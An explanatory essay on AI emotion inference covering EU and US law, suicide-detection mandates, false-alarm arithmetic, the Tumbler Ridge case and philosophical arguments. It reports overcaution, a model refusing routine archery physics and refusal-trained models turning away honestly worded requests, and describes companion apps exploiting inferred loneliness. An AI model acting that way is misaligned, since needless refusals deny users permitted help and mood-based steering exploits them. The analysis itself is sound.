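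### Data protection law and Budapest Bank

The GDPR still covers text that falls outside the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition. A score of 0.8 for anger attached to a named employee is personal data, whether it came from her voice or her emails. The employer needs a legal basis for creating it and has to tell her about it, and she has rights over it. Because the two laws define biometric data differently, tone analysis that doesn't serve to identify anyone may involve biometric data under the AI Act without involving the kind that the GDPR specially protects.

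The best-known European case on emotion analysis predates the AI Act. In February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €700,000 at the time. The bank had used software to search recordings of customer service calls for keywords and signs of the caller's emotional state. The software then ranked the calls so that staff could ring back customers who seemed dissatisfied.

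The bank argued that it had a legitimate interest in keeping its customers and improving its service. Under the GDPR, a company relying on this basis must weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned, and the authority found that the bank had not done so properly. The bank also had not adequately told callers that software was analysing their voices, or given them an effective way to object. Its own assessment had rated the processing as high-risk.

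The authority based the fine on ordinary data protection rules, such as those on legal basis, information and the right to object, rather than on the special protection for biometric data. Much of its reasoning would therefore still apply if the bank had analysed only transcripts. Under the AI Act, a bank that analysed callers' voices in the same way today would have to inform them under Article 50(3) and, from December 2027, meet the high-risk requirements, but it would probably face neither obligation if it analysed only transcripts.

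The European Commission stresses that telling people about an emotion recognition system, as the law requires, doesn't make the system lawful. Budapest Bank would have needed a valid legal basis for its analysis even if it had played every caller a clear announcement.

### Restrictions outside the EU

Illinois restricts emotion detection by profession rather than by type of data. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions or mental states, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or communicate with clients as a therapist would. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

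The Illinois law doesn't limit this rule to biometric data, so it appears to cover text. A therapist who pastes a client's message into a chatbot and asks whether the client sounds hopeless may be breaking it, though in the EU the same question would not count as emotion recognition. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work and record keeping, but they need the client's consent if it records or transcribes a session. If note-taking software writes that a client "seemed hopeless" instead of that she "said she felt hopeless," it appears to be detecting an emotion rather than reporting her words.

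The prohibition on detecting emotions applies to therapists but not to a general chatbot that someone confides in at home. Other laws instead require some chatbots to look for signs that a user may be suicidal.

British regulators have relied on warnings. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, told organisations to be wary of technologies that analyse emotions from biometric data, because the science did not support them and their use could lead to discrimination. Like the EU definition, the warning concerned faces, voices and bodies more than words.

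### AI companies' own rules

Some AI companies' written policies restrict emotion inference more broadly than EU law does. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to infer an individual's emotions in workplaces and educational settings, except where necessary for medical or safety reasons. The wording closely follows Article 5(1)(f), which also doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission's guidelines limit the article to emotions inferred from biometric data, but they don't apply to OpenAI's policy. An employer that uses an OpenAI model to score staff emails for anger could therefore comply with the AI Act and still breach its contract with OpenAI.

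Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 goes further and prohibits building or supporting systems that infer people's emotions, whether or not they are used in work or education. The rule appears among others about surveillance and censorship, which suggests that Anthropic had monitoring in mind. Microsoft's best-known restriction dates from 2022, when it announced that it would retire the features of its facial analysis service that claimed to infer emotional states.

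Read literally, these policies would forbid some of the most ordinary uses of a chatbot. An employee who pastes in the message about the report and asks "Is she angry with me?" is asking the chatbot to infer an individual's emotions at work. OpenAI probably didn't mean to prohibit this, and chatbots routinely answer such questions. The policies make more sense as rules for organisations that build monitoring tools. But their wording doesn't make this clear, and a developer can't tell for certain whether a customer service bot may note that a caller is upset.

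## Signs of danger: suicide, threats and harmful requests

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers who want to infer people's emotions, yet both companies scan their own users' conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. The difference is largely explained by how much harm a mistake can do. Missing the irritation in "Fine. I'll redo the whole report myself tonight" leaves a colleague annoyed a little longer, but if a model misses a plan for suicide or for an attack, someone may die. California and New York now require some chatbots to look for signs of suicide. Few people are in such danger, though, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms, and the right response to an alarm depends on how much harm that response would do if the alarm were false.

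### Laws that require detection

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can maintain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. According to a summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), operators need a protocol for referring users who express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. Operators must publish the details of the protocol on their websites. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that they need procedures to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm.

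From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made. A high number alone won't show whether many users were in danger or the detector reacts to harmless remarks. Operators must also measure suicidal ideation by evidence-based methods, but the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, notes that the law gives no guidance on suitable ones. People injured by a violation of the law can sue, according to the enacted version in LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

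New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires every AI companion to have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, the lawyer Adine Mitrani explains in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. According to a legal comparison on Mondaq, the law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm or explain what is reasonable beyond the referral.

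Both laws depend on what users express, so they don't require a chatbot to detect despair that a user hides completely. But people can express despair indirectly. "This meeting is killing me" is almost always a figure of speech. "I've given the dog to my sister, she'll be better off there" mentions neither death nor sadness, and could be a warning sign or a remark about moving house. Operators have to decide for themselves how to treat the second sentence. They can be penalized for missing a case but not for giving someone an unneeded helpline number, so a cautious operator will probably refer too many people.

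China has rules for services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in sustained emotional interaction. Five agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that they took effect on 15 July. According to Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they forbid content that encourages self-harm or suicide, and content that makes users emotionally dependent in ways that could distort their real relationships.

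A draft from December 2025 went further than the American laws. It would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft might cover only AI companions or almost all chatbots. Assessing emotions in general is much harder than reacting to suicidal statements, because models are poor at inferring what people feel from what they write. But the draft isn't binding, so what companies must detect today depends on the final measures.

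### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 1,000 are at risk of suicide. A detector catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. The chance that a flagged person is at risk is

$$p = \frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.083$$

Only about 8% of the flags are right, although the detector is correct about 99% of all users.

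The developers could demand stronger evidence before the detector flags anyone. Suppose a stricter setting catches 600 of the 1,000 people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. False alarms fall to 999, and 37.5% of the flags are right, but the detector misses 300 more people at risk. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which says that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

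The calculation also requires knowing who is at risk, but developers mostly have labels assigned by observers. Someone who writes nothing unusual may be in more danger than someone who writes about wanting to die.

### What an alarm justifies

An 8% chance of danger can be enough for one response and far too little for another. Let $B$ be the good that a response does for someone at risk, and $C$ the harm it does to someone who isn't. On average, the response does more good than harm when $pB > (1-p)C$, or

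$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

The ratios below are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary:

| Response | Good to someone at risk, compared with harm to someone who isn't | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 200 to 1 | 0.5% |
| Ask whether the person is thinking of suicide | 50 to 1 | 2% |
| Alert a parent or friend | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| Send the police | 1 to 1 | 50% |

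With these ratios, the detector's flags justify the first two responses but not the others. If the chatbot shows a helpline number to everyone flagged, 900 people see a number they might use and 9,990 see one they don't need. If the company sends the police to everyone flagged, officers will visit 9,990 people who are in no danger, and some of those visits could frighten or injure someone.

People can reasonably disagree about the ratios. Someone who thinks preventing one death justifies a hundred needless police visits might put the last threshold near 1%. But $B$ has to reflect the chance that a visit prevents a death, and a visit may go badly even for a person who is at risk. Police visits could also make detection worse, because some users will stop confiding in the chatbot if they learn that a bleak remark can bring an officer to their home.

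Before doing anything drastic, a company can have people review the flags. Suppose reviewers confirm 80% of the true alarms and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. That leaves 720 true alarms and about 500 false ones, which raises $p$ from 8% to 59%. Involving the police might then be justified, at least by the table's ratios. But the reviewers will have read the private conversations of 9,990 people who weren't in danger, and the two stages together will have missed 280 of the 1,000 who were.

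The false alarms may also affect some groups more than others. The models that Dorn and colleagues tested mislabeled tweets in African American English as angry much more often than other tweets. Their study did not cover threats, but if a threat detector had the same fault, a disproportionate share of the false alarms it sent to reviewers would be about speakers of the dialect, and the reviewers might make the same mistake.

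### What companies have published

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For every 100 million weekly users, that is 150,000 people. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users are in more than one of these groups.

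OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. If its measuring system wrongly included 0.1% of unaffected users, about two-thirds of the 0.15% would be errors. The figure also covers only people who mention suicide to ChatGPT, so it isn't an estimate of how many users are at risk.

OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader judged that 91% of the replies complied with the company's guidelines, compared with 77% for the version of GPT-5 released that August. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

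The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, and these percentages aren't corrected for chance. If each clinician approved half the replies, kappa, which does correct for chance, would be about 0.42 to 0.54. If each approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. A model can't score much higher than the clinicians' rate of agreement on a test of "the right reply" without learning one group of clinicians' preferences.

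Anthropic uses a small classifier to scan conversations on its Claude website and app. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thinking, a banner appears with a helpline or other support for the user's country. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide or self-harm, so the banner is not a judgement that the user is suicidal. The system doesn't need to determine that, because showing the banner unnecessarily does little harm.

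Anthropic's tests suggest that long conversations are harder for its models to handle than single messages. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, and refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on related topics. In conversations with several exchanges, it responded appropriately 86% of the time, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic notes that users' intentions are often ambiguous. A question about a suicidal character might come from a novelist or from someone at risk, and it may take ten more messages before the model can tell which.

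Anthropic also had its models take over real conversations in which older versions of Claude had sometimes responded badly. Opus 4.5 recovered appropriately in 91% of these and Opus 4.1 in 36%. But in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how these models discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by changing the instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's own site. A developer who builds another product on the same model would need to write equivalent instructions.

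In a post about helping people in crisis, OpenAI said its safeguards had a similar weakness. They had sometimes failed to block content, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. Both companies' scores measure the quality of the replies, not how many users went on to call a helpline or whether anyone was safer as a result.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself. As DW reported, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

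In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and the company sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to report the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules, but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a report. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account and told the police about it.

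Families of the victims dispute that the company exercised proper judgement. One complaint from April 2026, described by Michigan Public (2026), alleges that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", that the safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, and that the company's leaders chose only to deactivate the account. Both this and O'Leary's version could be true, because employees may have wanted to report a case that managers thought fell below the threshold.

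The detector worked on either version of events, and the disagreement is about what OpenAI should have done next. Whether someone has used a chatbot to plan violence depends mainly on what they typed, but their text is a much less reliable guide to whether they intend to carry out the plan. OpenAI needed only the first judgement to ban the account. The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT, and it gave nobody outside the company a chance to intervene.

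OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. Its reviewers can now find a credible and imminent risk even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that trigger the automated system.

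According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff now examine each flagged conversation in context and can ban the user. They pass more serious cases to a deeper investigation, in which mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It may also alert the parents of a teenager in acute distress if their accounts are linked, without giving them access to the conversations. In April 2026 it was planning a similar feature that would let adults choose someone for OpenAI to contact.

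Looser criteria will produce more mistaken reports, and attackers are much rarer than people at risk of suicide. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts flagged for violence, and five of the users would go on to attack someone. If the reviewers report four of the five and 2% of the others, the police will receive about 204 reports, only four of which will concern a future attacker. Reporting could still be worthwhile, since one attack can kill many people, but the number of mistaken reports would be a good reason for the police to begin with discreet enquiries.

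Outsiders can't replace these invented figures with real ones. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, and more than 126,000 reports of suspected child exploitation, but it doesn't list how many reports the company made to the police about possible violence. Without that number and some record of what the police found, outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is too low or still too high.

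OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for violence as well as for suicide and self-harm, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September.

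### Judging the asker or the answer

Reviewers can look through months of an account's history, but a model that receives a request for possibly dangerous information often has only one message to judge by and has to answer within seconds.

Developers used to train models mainly to judge whether the user meant harm, and then either answer in full or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same hazardous technical details. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. A model trained this way favours people who can hide their purpose, and may refuse honest people who phrase things badly.

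Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained models to judge their own answers instead. For each answer, one grader gives a safety score $s$ and another a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. The model learns to maximise the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose that a full answer to a risky question would be very helpful but unsafe, with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, so it gets 0.10. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might have $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, and get 0.50. The model therefore learns to give partial help where a full answer would be dangerous. If the full answer is harmless, its safety score is 1, and withholding details doesn't raise the reward.

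Under OpenAI's policy on illegal activity, a response is unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning it makes a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves operate, but may not give instructions for stealing a particular car. It should refuse to give even general information if the user announces a plan to hurt someone.

To compare the two methods, the researchers trained two otherwise similar models and had people judge their answers to 2,000 real requests about illegal activity. The judges rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. However, an automated grader found that the new model gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests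 about illegal activity, though these tended to be less harmful than the other model's unsafe answers.

Other researchers want to make a model's refusals more useful without relaxing the limits on what it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as it answers, so that a refusal comes with an explanation and constructive alternatives.

The asker's purpose still matters when a model judges a request by what the answer would contain. The expected harm from answering is roughly the chance that the asker means harm, multiplied by how much the answer would help them and by the damage they could do. If the answer only repeats a school textbook, it adds almost no help, and the model can respond without knowing who is asking. If the answer could help someone kill thousands of people, the model should withhold it even if 99,999 in 100,000 askers mean no harm. Purpose matters most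 between these extremes, where the model usually has poor evidence of it because people who mean harm have a reason to lie. An announced plan to cause harm is better evidence, since few people who mean no harm would claim to have one except as a joke.

### Long-distance archery

A model can also misjudge what its answer would enable. When OpenAI released a new ChatGPT model in March 2026, it published two replies to a user who wanted help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". The reply from the older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, began with a refusal to help anyone hit a real target at long range, because that might make a weapon more effective. It then offered help with general physics, a story or a simulation, and ended by asking whether the user meant one of these or real archery.

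The newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, asked for the arrow's speed, the distance and the wind. It then worked through an example for an arrow leaving the bow at 91 metres per second. Without air resistance, the range is

$$R = \frac{v^2 \sin(2\theta)}{g}$$

which gives about 845 metres at an angle of 45 degrees, although the model added that real arrows typically fly 200 to 350 metres. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) presents this as an improvement because the model gets straight to the answer.

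GPT-5.2's caution protected nobody, since its reply included the same formula. Its question about purpose was also of little use, because it promised a "safe version" whatever the user answered, and anyone planning to hurt someone could have said they were studying physics. GPT-5.3's questions were about things that would change the calculation.

The two replies aren't a clean comparison between judging a user's purpose and judging the answer. OpenAI had adopted its new training method with GPT-5, before either model, and the reason in GPT-5.2's reply was about what its answer might enable. GPT-5.2 seems to have overestimated the danger of a calculation that archers and physics students do all the time.

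A model also can't decide when to offer support just by considering what its answer would enable. Suppose a user asks for the largest safe dose of a common painkiller. The information is on the packet, so the model can give it to almost anyone. But if the user wrote an hour earlier that they couldn't see a reason to go on, the model should ask how they are and tell them where to get help, and it may need to handle the dose question differently. To do this, it has to connect the two messages and infer that the user may be in danger.

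## Moral arguments for and against telling people what they feel

Inferring from a remark that someone is suicidal can be justified because it may save their life. Most feelings are less serious, and much of the case against inferring them is that the model may be wrong. More accurate models would weaken that objection, but some other objections, and the main arguments for attribution, would apply even if the model were never wrong.

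### First-person authority

If someone says they are in pain, it would be odd to ask how they know. Philosophers call this special standing first-person authority, and it suggests an argument against telling people what they feel:

1. People have the final say on what they feel.
2. A model that tells someone what they feel takes that say away from them.
3. It is wrong to take it away.
4. So a model should not tell people what they feel.

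People don't always know their own feelings best, though "the final say" could imply that they do. A friend may notice someone's jealousy before that person does. If the model is never wrong, anyone who disagrees with it must be mistaken.

The argument is stronger if it means that others should defer to a person's own account of their feelings, whether or not it is correct. Doctors defer in this way when a patient refuses treatment. The comparison is imperfect, since refusing treatment is a decision and being angry is not. Still, overruling someone about their own feelings treats them as unreliable about their own life. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls a wrong done to someone as a knower "epistemic injustice", and *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* examines whether automated profiling can cause it.

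Constructed emotion theory raises the further worry that a model's attribution could become correct partly because the model made it. Someone who feels tense and hasn't yet interpreted the feeling might settle on anger because a model suggested it.

But a person who is told "You sound angry" can reply that they're just tired, so the remark doesn't have to take away their say over what they feel. They lose that say if the model insists, or if other people trust its judgment over theirs. The argument is therefore a good reason not to overrule people about their feelings, but not a reason to avoid mentioning feelings altogether.

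### Inferential privacy

Inferential privacy is control over what others can work out from the information a person shares. Researchers often overlook it. Chowdhary and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers on privacy in emotion AI and found that most treated the input data as sensitive, but very few treated the inferred emotions that way. The argument runs:

1. People are entitled to keep their feelings to themselves.
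2. Someone who doesn't mention a feeling has chosen to keep it to themselves.
3. A model that infers the feeling finds it out anyway.
4. So the inference invades their privacy.

People who don't state a feeling aren't always trying to hide it. The writer of "Fine. I'll redo the whole report myself tonight" may hope that the colleague notices the anger. The entitlement is also too broad, because people can't help showing some of what they feel. If every involuntary disclosure violated a right, noticing someone blush would violate one. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has used a similar point to defend security cameras. He argues that if a neighbour may watch the street from a window, critics need to explain what is different about a camera.

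Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, tries to answer him by narrowing the right, so that it is violated only when someone loses the ability to manage how easily others can read their feelings. Prégent imagines a hospital with a perfectly accurate emotion detector. Marie, a senior surgeon in the middle of a custody dispute, arrives at work outwardly calm. In front of her colleagues, a screen displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed", and the system stops her from signing pre-operative orders and invites her to a well-being session. The detector is right, but she can no longer keep her divorce out of the operating theatre.

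Prégent argues that a perfect emotion detector that is always available differs in kind from people reading each other's emotions. Colleagues who read a person's face see only part of what that person feels, may be mistaken and can change their minds, which leaves the person some room to decide how to appear. The detector removes this room.

This is a good objection to constant monitoring, but a weaker one to a model that reads a single message. Prégent assumes from the start that the perfect detector has already become a different practice. Someone writing to a chatbot can still reword a sentence or leave something out, which is much harder if a system reads everything they write at work.

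### Wronging by belief

Some philosophers think a person can wrong another merely by believing something about them, which they call doxastic wronging. *Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder, 2018) describes a recovering alcoholic who gets through a reception without drinking, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. At home, his wife smells the wine and concludes that he has relapsed. She could apologise for the look in her eyes or for not investigating further, but neither apology would satisfy him if she still believed he had relapsed. Basu and Schroeder take this as evidence that the belief itself wrongs him.

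Applied to an accurate model, the argument would be:

1. A belief about someone can wrong them, even if nobody acts on it.
2. This can be so even if the belief is true.
3. A model that infers a feeling has a belief, or something close enough to one.
4. So a model can wrong someone just by correctly inferring what they feel.

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, reject the first step. They think the wrong lies in something connected to the belief, such as not waiting to hear the husband's explanation, rather than in the belief itself. They also point out that he would still be hurt if his wife's confidence that he had relapsed rose from 10% to 80%, even if she didn't quite believe it. Basu and Schroeder argue that a belief with high moral stakes requires more evidence, but this doesn't explain why she shouldn't become more confident when she gets new evidence.

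The problem matters because many models produce a score, such as 0.8 for anger, instead of an outright judgement. A defender could reply that a belief, unlike a score, settles a question. But then a score would wrong nobody until someone treated it as a settled answer.

Philosophers also dispute whether a true belief can wrong someone. In *When Beliefs Wrong*, Schroeder (2018) holds that a belief wrongs a person only if it is false and diminishes them. His example is a manager who suspects that a young married woman wants a job for its maternity benefits. If she does, the manager's belief doesn't wrong her. On this view, the argument doesn't apply to accurate inferences. In *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, Basu (2018) objects that accounts limited to false or irrational beliefs can't explain what is wrong with a racist whose beliefs fit the evidence in an unjust world.

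In *Wronging in Believing*, Crawford looks instead at how someone reaches a belief. Agnes, a white member of a club with a racist history, sees a Black member and takes him for an attendant. Bert makes the same mistake only because he has never been to such a club and thinks that only attendants wear tuxedos. They believe the same thing, but only Agnes seems to wrong the man. Crawford concludes that a belief can wrong someone if it rests on a kind of inference that people would have strong enough objections to. This version seems the most useful for judging models. A writer has little reason to object if a model infers anger from their complaint about a colleague, but good reason if it infers anger from their dialect, even when it is right.

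It is also unclear whether a model's internal states are enough like beliefs. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, think most of their claims require only belief-like states, but they disagree about a central case. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to a white man with two armed robberies and one attempted armed robbery. One author thinks the score itself wronged Borden, while the other doesn't think it would have if nobody had ever acted on it or made it known.

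Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, connect the wrong to how people expect others to think of them. People have such expectations of a spouse, but not obviously of a chatbot. The argument depends on three disputed claims, so it is a weak reason to stop a model from making accurate inferences.

### The manipulation argument

A lonely person is about to log off from a companion app at midnight. If the app has inferred the loneliness, it can choose that moment to plead with them to stay, or to offer a paid upgrade. The general argument is:

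1. Knowing someone's mood makes it easier to steer them.
2. Companies can profit by steering people against their own interests, and some will.
3. So a company's model that infers moods exposes people to exploitation.

Greater accuracy makes this problem worse, because a company that judges someone's mood correctly can time its pitch better. How far companies profit at their users' expense depends on how they make money. An app that earns more the longer people stay has a stronger motive to do so than one that charges a fixed fee and gains nothing from longer conversations.

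Using someone's mood to influence them can be acceptable, as when a considerate friend waits until someone has calmed down before giving them bad news. Whether it is wrong depends on whose interests the influence serves and whether the person would object if they knew how it worked. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to restrict what companies do with inferences than to ban the inferences. *A Duty of Loyalty for Emotion Data* (2025) takes this approach, proposing a legal duty of loyalty for those who handle such data.

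A ban on inferring moods might not prevent the exploitation. A model trained to prolong conversations could learn which replies to which messages keep people talking, without labelling anyone lonely.

### Care, disclosure and neglect

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Is it normal for biopsy results to take two weeks?" "Yes" is a correct answer, but a good one also takes into account that the user is probably frightened. This example supports an argument from care:

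1. Helping someone well often depends on how they feel.
2. A model can deliberately take a feeling into account only if it infers it.
3. A model that offers help should try to help well.
4. So a model should sometimes infer what people feel.

The argument from care concerns the quality of the help, so it doesn't depend on whether a model has feelings of its own, which a critic might say care requires. It doesn't apply to every request, since a user's mood rarely affects how to sort a spreadsheet. Its main limitation is that it supports inferring a feeling but not necessarily stating it. A nurse, for example, can slow down for a frightened patient without mentioning the fear.

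Some people want the listener to acknowledge the feeling:

1. People often express a feeling so that the listener will recognise it.
2. A listener who ignores such a feeling has failed to understand them.
3. A model should try to understand what people tell it.
4. So a model should recognise the feelings that people express to it for this purpose.

If a user writes "I've been dreading this meeting all week" and the model replies only with an agenda, it may have missed part of what the user meant, in Grice's sense of what a speaker intends to communicate. First-person authority, the presumption that people know their own feelings best, supports attributing dread to the user here, because the model is accepting the user's own account.

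Recognition also matters to people's relationships. *The Surprising Power of Sadness* cites evidence that people who suppress their emotions receive less social support and feel less close to others. That research doesn't show that acknowledgement from a chatbot has the same benefits. The argument from disclosure also applies only to feelings that someone chose to express, to a listener they chose.

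A third argument concerns people who say little about their distress:

1. Ignoring someone's distress can wrong them if it would cost little to help.
2. Models meet many distressed people whom they could help at little cost.
3. A model that never inferred feelings would ignore many of them.
4. So a rule against ever inferring feelings would wrong some people.

Strictly speaking, the duty falls on the company that builds the service. The duty is stronger if the company invites people to confide in its app than if it offers a translation tool. The argument is weakest where it claims that helping does little harm. Giving a user a helpline number does almost none, but Marie's hospital also meant to help her, and she lost some of her authority at work as a result.

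### Three uses of a correct inference

How the moral arguments apply to an inference depends on who learns of it. Suppose Ruth uses a chatbot that her employer provides. She writes, "I'm redoing the whole report myself tonight. Can you fix the formatting of these tables?" The model correctly infers that she is angry with the colleague who left the report unfinished. It could skip the pleasantries, fix the tables and keep no record of the inference. It could also tell Ruth that she is angry with her colleague, or tell her employer.

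| Argument | Never spoken | Told to Ruth | Sent to her employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person authority | Fails | Survives if the model overrules her | Survives |
| Inferential privacy | Weak | Weak if nobody else can see | Strong |
| Wronging by belief | Weak | Weak | Somewhat stronger |
| Manipulation | Survives | Weaker, because she can see the inference | Strong |
| Care | Survives | Survives if hearing it helps her | Mostly fails |
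| Disclosure | Survives only if she wanted recognition, which silence doesn't give | Survives if she wanted recognition | Fails |
| Neglect | Weak, since she is only angry | Weak | Fails unless someone is in danger |

The unspoken inference is the hardest to object to, as long as it only makes the reply more useful. Ruth remains free to describe her own feelings, and no one else learns of them. But she can't object to an influence she doesn't notice. If the model used her anger to recommend a paid product for people who end up doing everyone else's work, the manipulation argument would fully apply. The inference is also easier to object to if the system stores it, because her employer might read it later.

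Telling Ruth what the model has inferred lets her dispute it or ask the model to stick to the tables. But she didn't ask for a comment on her mood, and she may write more guardedly afterwards. Privacy also depends on who else can see the screen. In another of Prégent's examples, Alfred wears a device that tracks his emotions. At dinner, while a friend's spouse is speaking, his phone displays a message meant only for him, "arousal spike (87%)", and two other guests see it.

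Even an accurate inference about Ruth's feelings should not be justified to her employer on the grounds of accuracy, because her manager can use it to mark her down as difficult, or wait for a calmer day to ask her for more unpaid work. The claim that people can be wronged by what others believe about them is also more plausible here, because a manager certainly has beliefs and a chatbot may not, though it is still disputed whether true beliefs can wrong anyone. The manager might use the information to lighten Ruth's workload, but she could have asked for that herself. The employer also can't argue that Ruth disclosed her feelings, since anything she chose to express was meant for the chatbot.

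According to The Conversation, more than half of large American employers use emotion AI to infer their employees' internal states. The EU's workplace ban on emotion AI probably wouldn't protect Ruth, because the model used only her typed words.

### Where people accept emotion inference

Public attitudes show what people expect, which matters to the arguments about privacy and care, but they can't settle whether an inference wrongs someone. Much of the research on these attitudes comes from Nazanin Andalibi, Kat Roemmich and their colleagues at the University of Michigan.

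UMSI's *Feeling unheard* (2025), a university summary of a study by Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber, reports a survey of nearly 600 people in the United States about emotion AI in 11 settings, including workplaces, job interviews, schools, cars and children's toys. Comfort was low in every setting, though highest in health care. People were somewhat more comfortable with AI that detects happiness or surprise. The summary says that minorities were less comfortable, but also that people of colour were more comfortable than white people in most settings, with exceptions such as job interviews. Marginalised groups may therefore not all hold the same view.

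In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed written answers from 395 American adults who had read scenarios in which an employer inferred emotions for a helpful purpose, such as diagnosing mental illness early. Even so, 32% saw no benefit to themselves. About 16% thought early detection of a health condition could help them, and one participant with a mental health condition welcomed the idea of an employer who cared about it. But even people who saw benefits described many risks, such as discrimination or job loss. Some expected to hide their feelings or quit. Corvite and colleagues conclude that some harms would remain even if the technology became accurate and unbiased.

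Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers for *Emotion AI at Work* and found that the workers regarded emotion AI as a deep violation of privacy. It could also pressure workers to look happy when they are upset. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these concerns are.

The purpose of an inference also affects whether people accept it. Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 300 American adults and another 385 who belonged to ethnic or gender minorities or had a mental illness. Participants judged 56 scenarios that combined two settings, two kinds of data and 14 purposes. Their judgements were generally unfavourable, even though the scenarios assumed consent and confidentiality.

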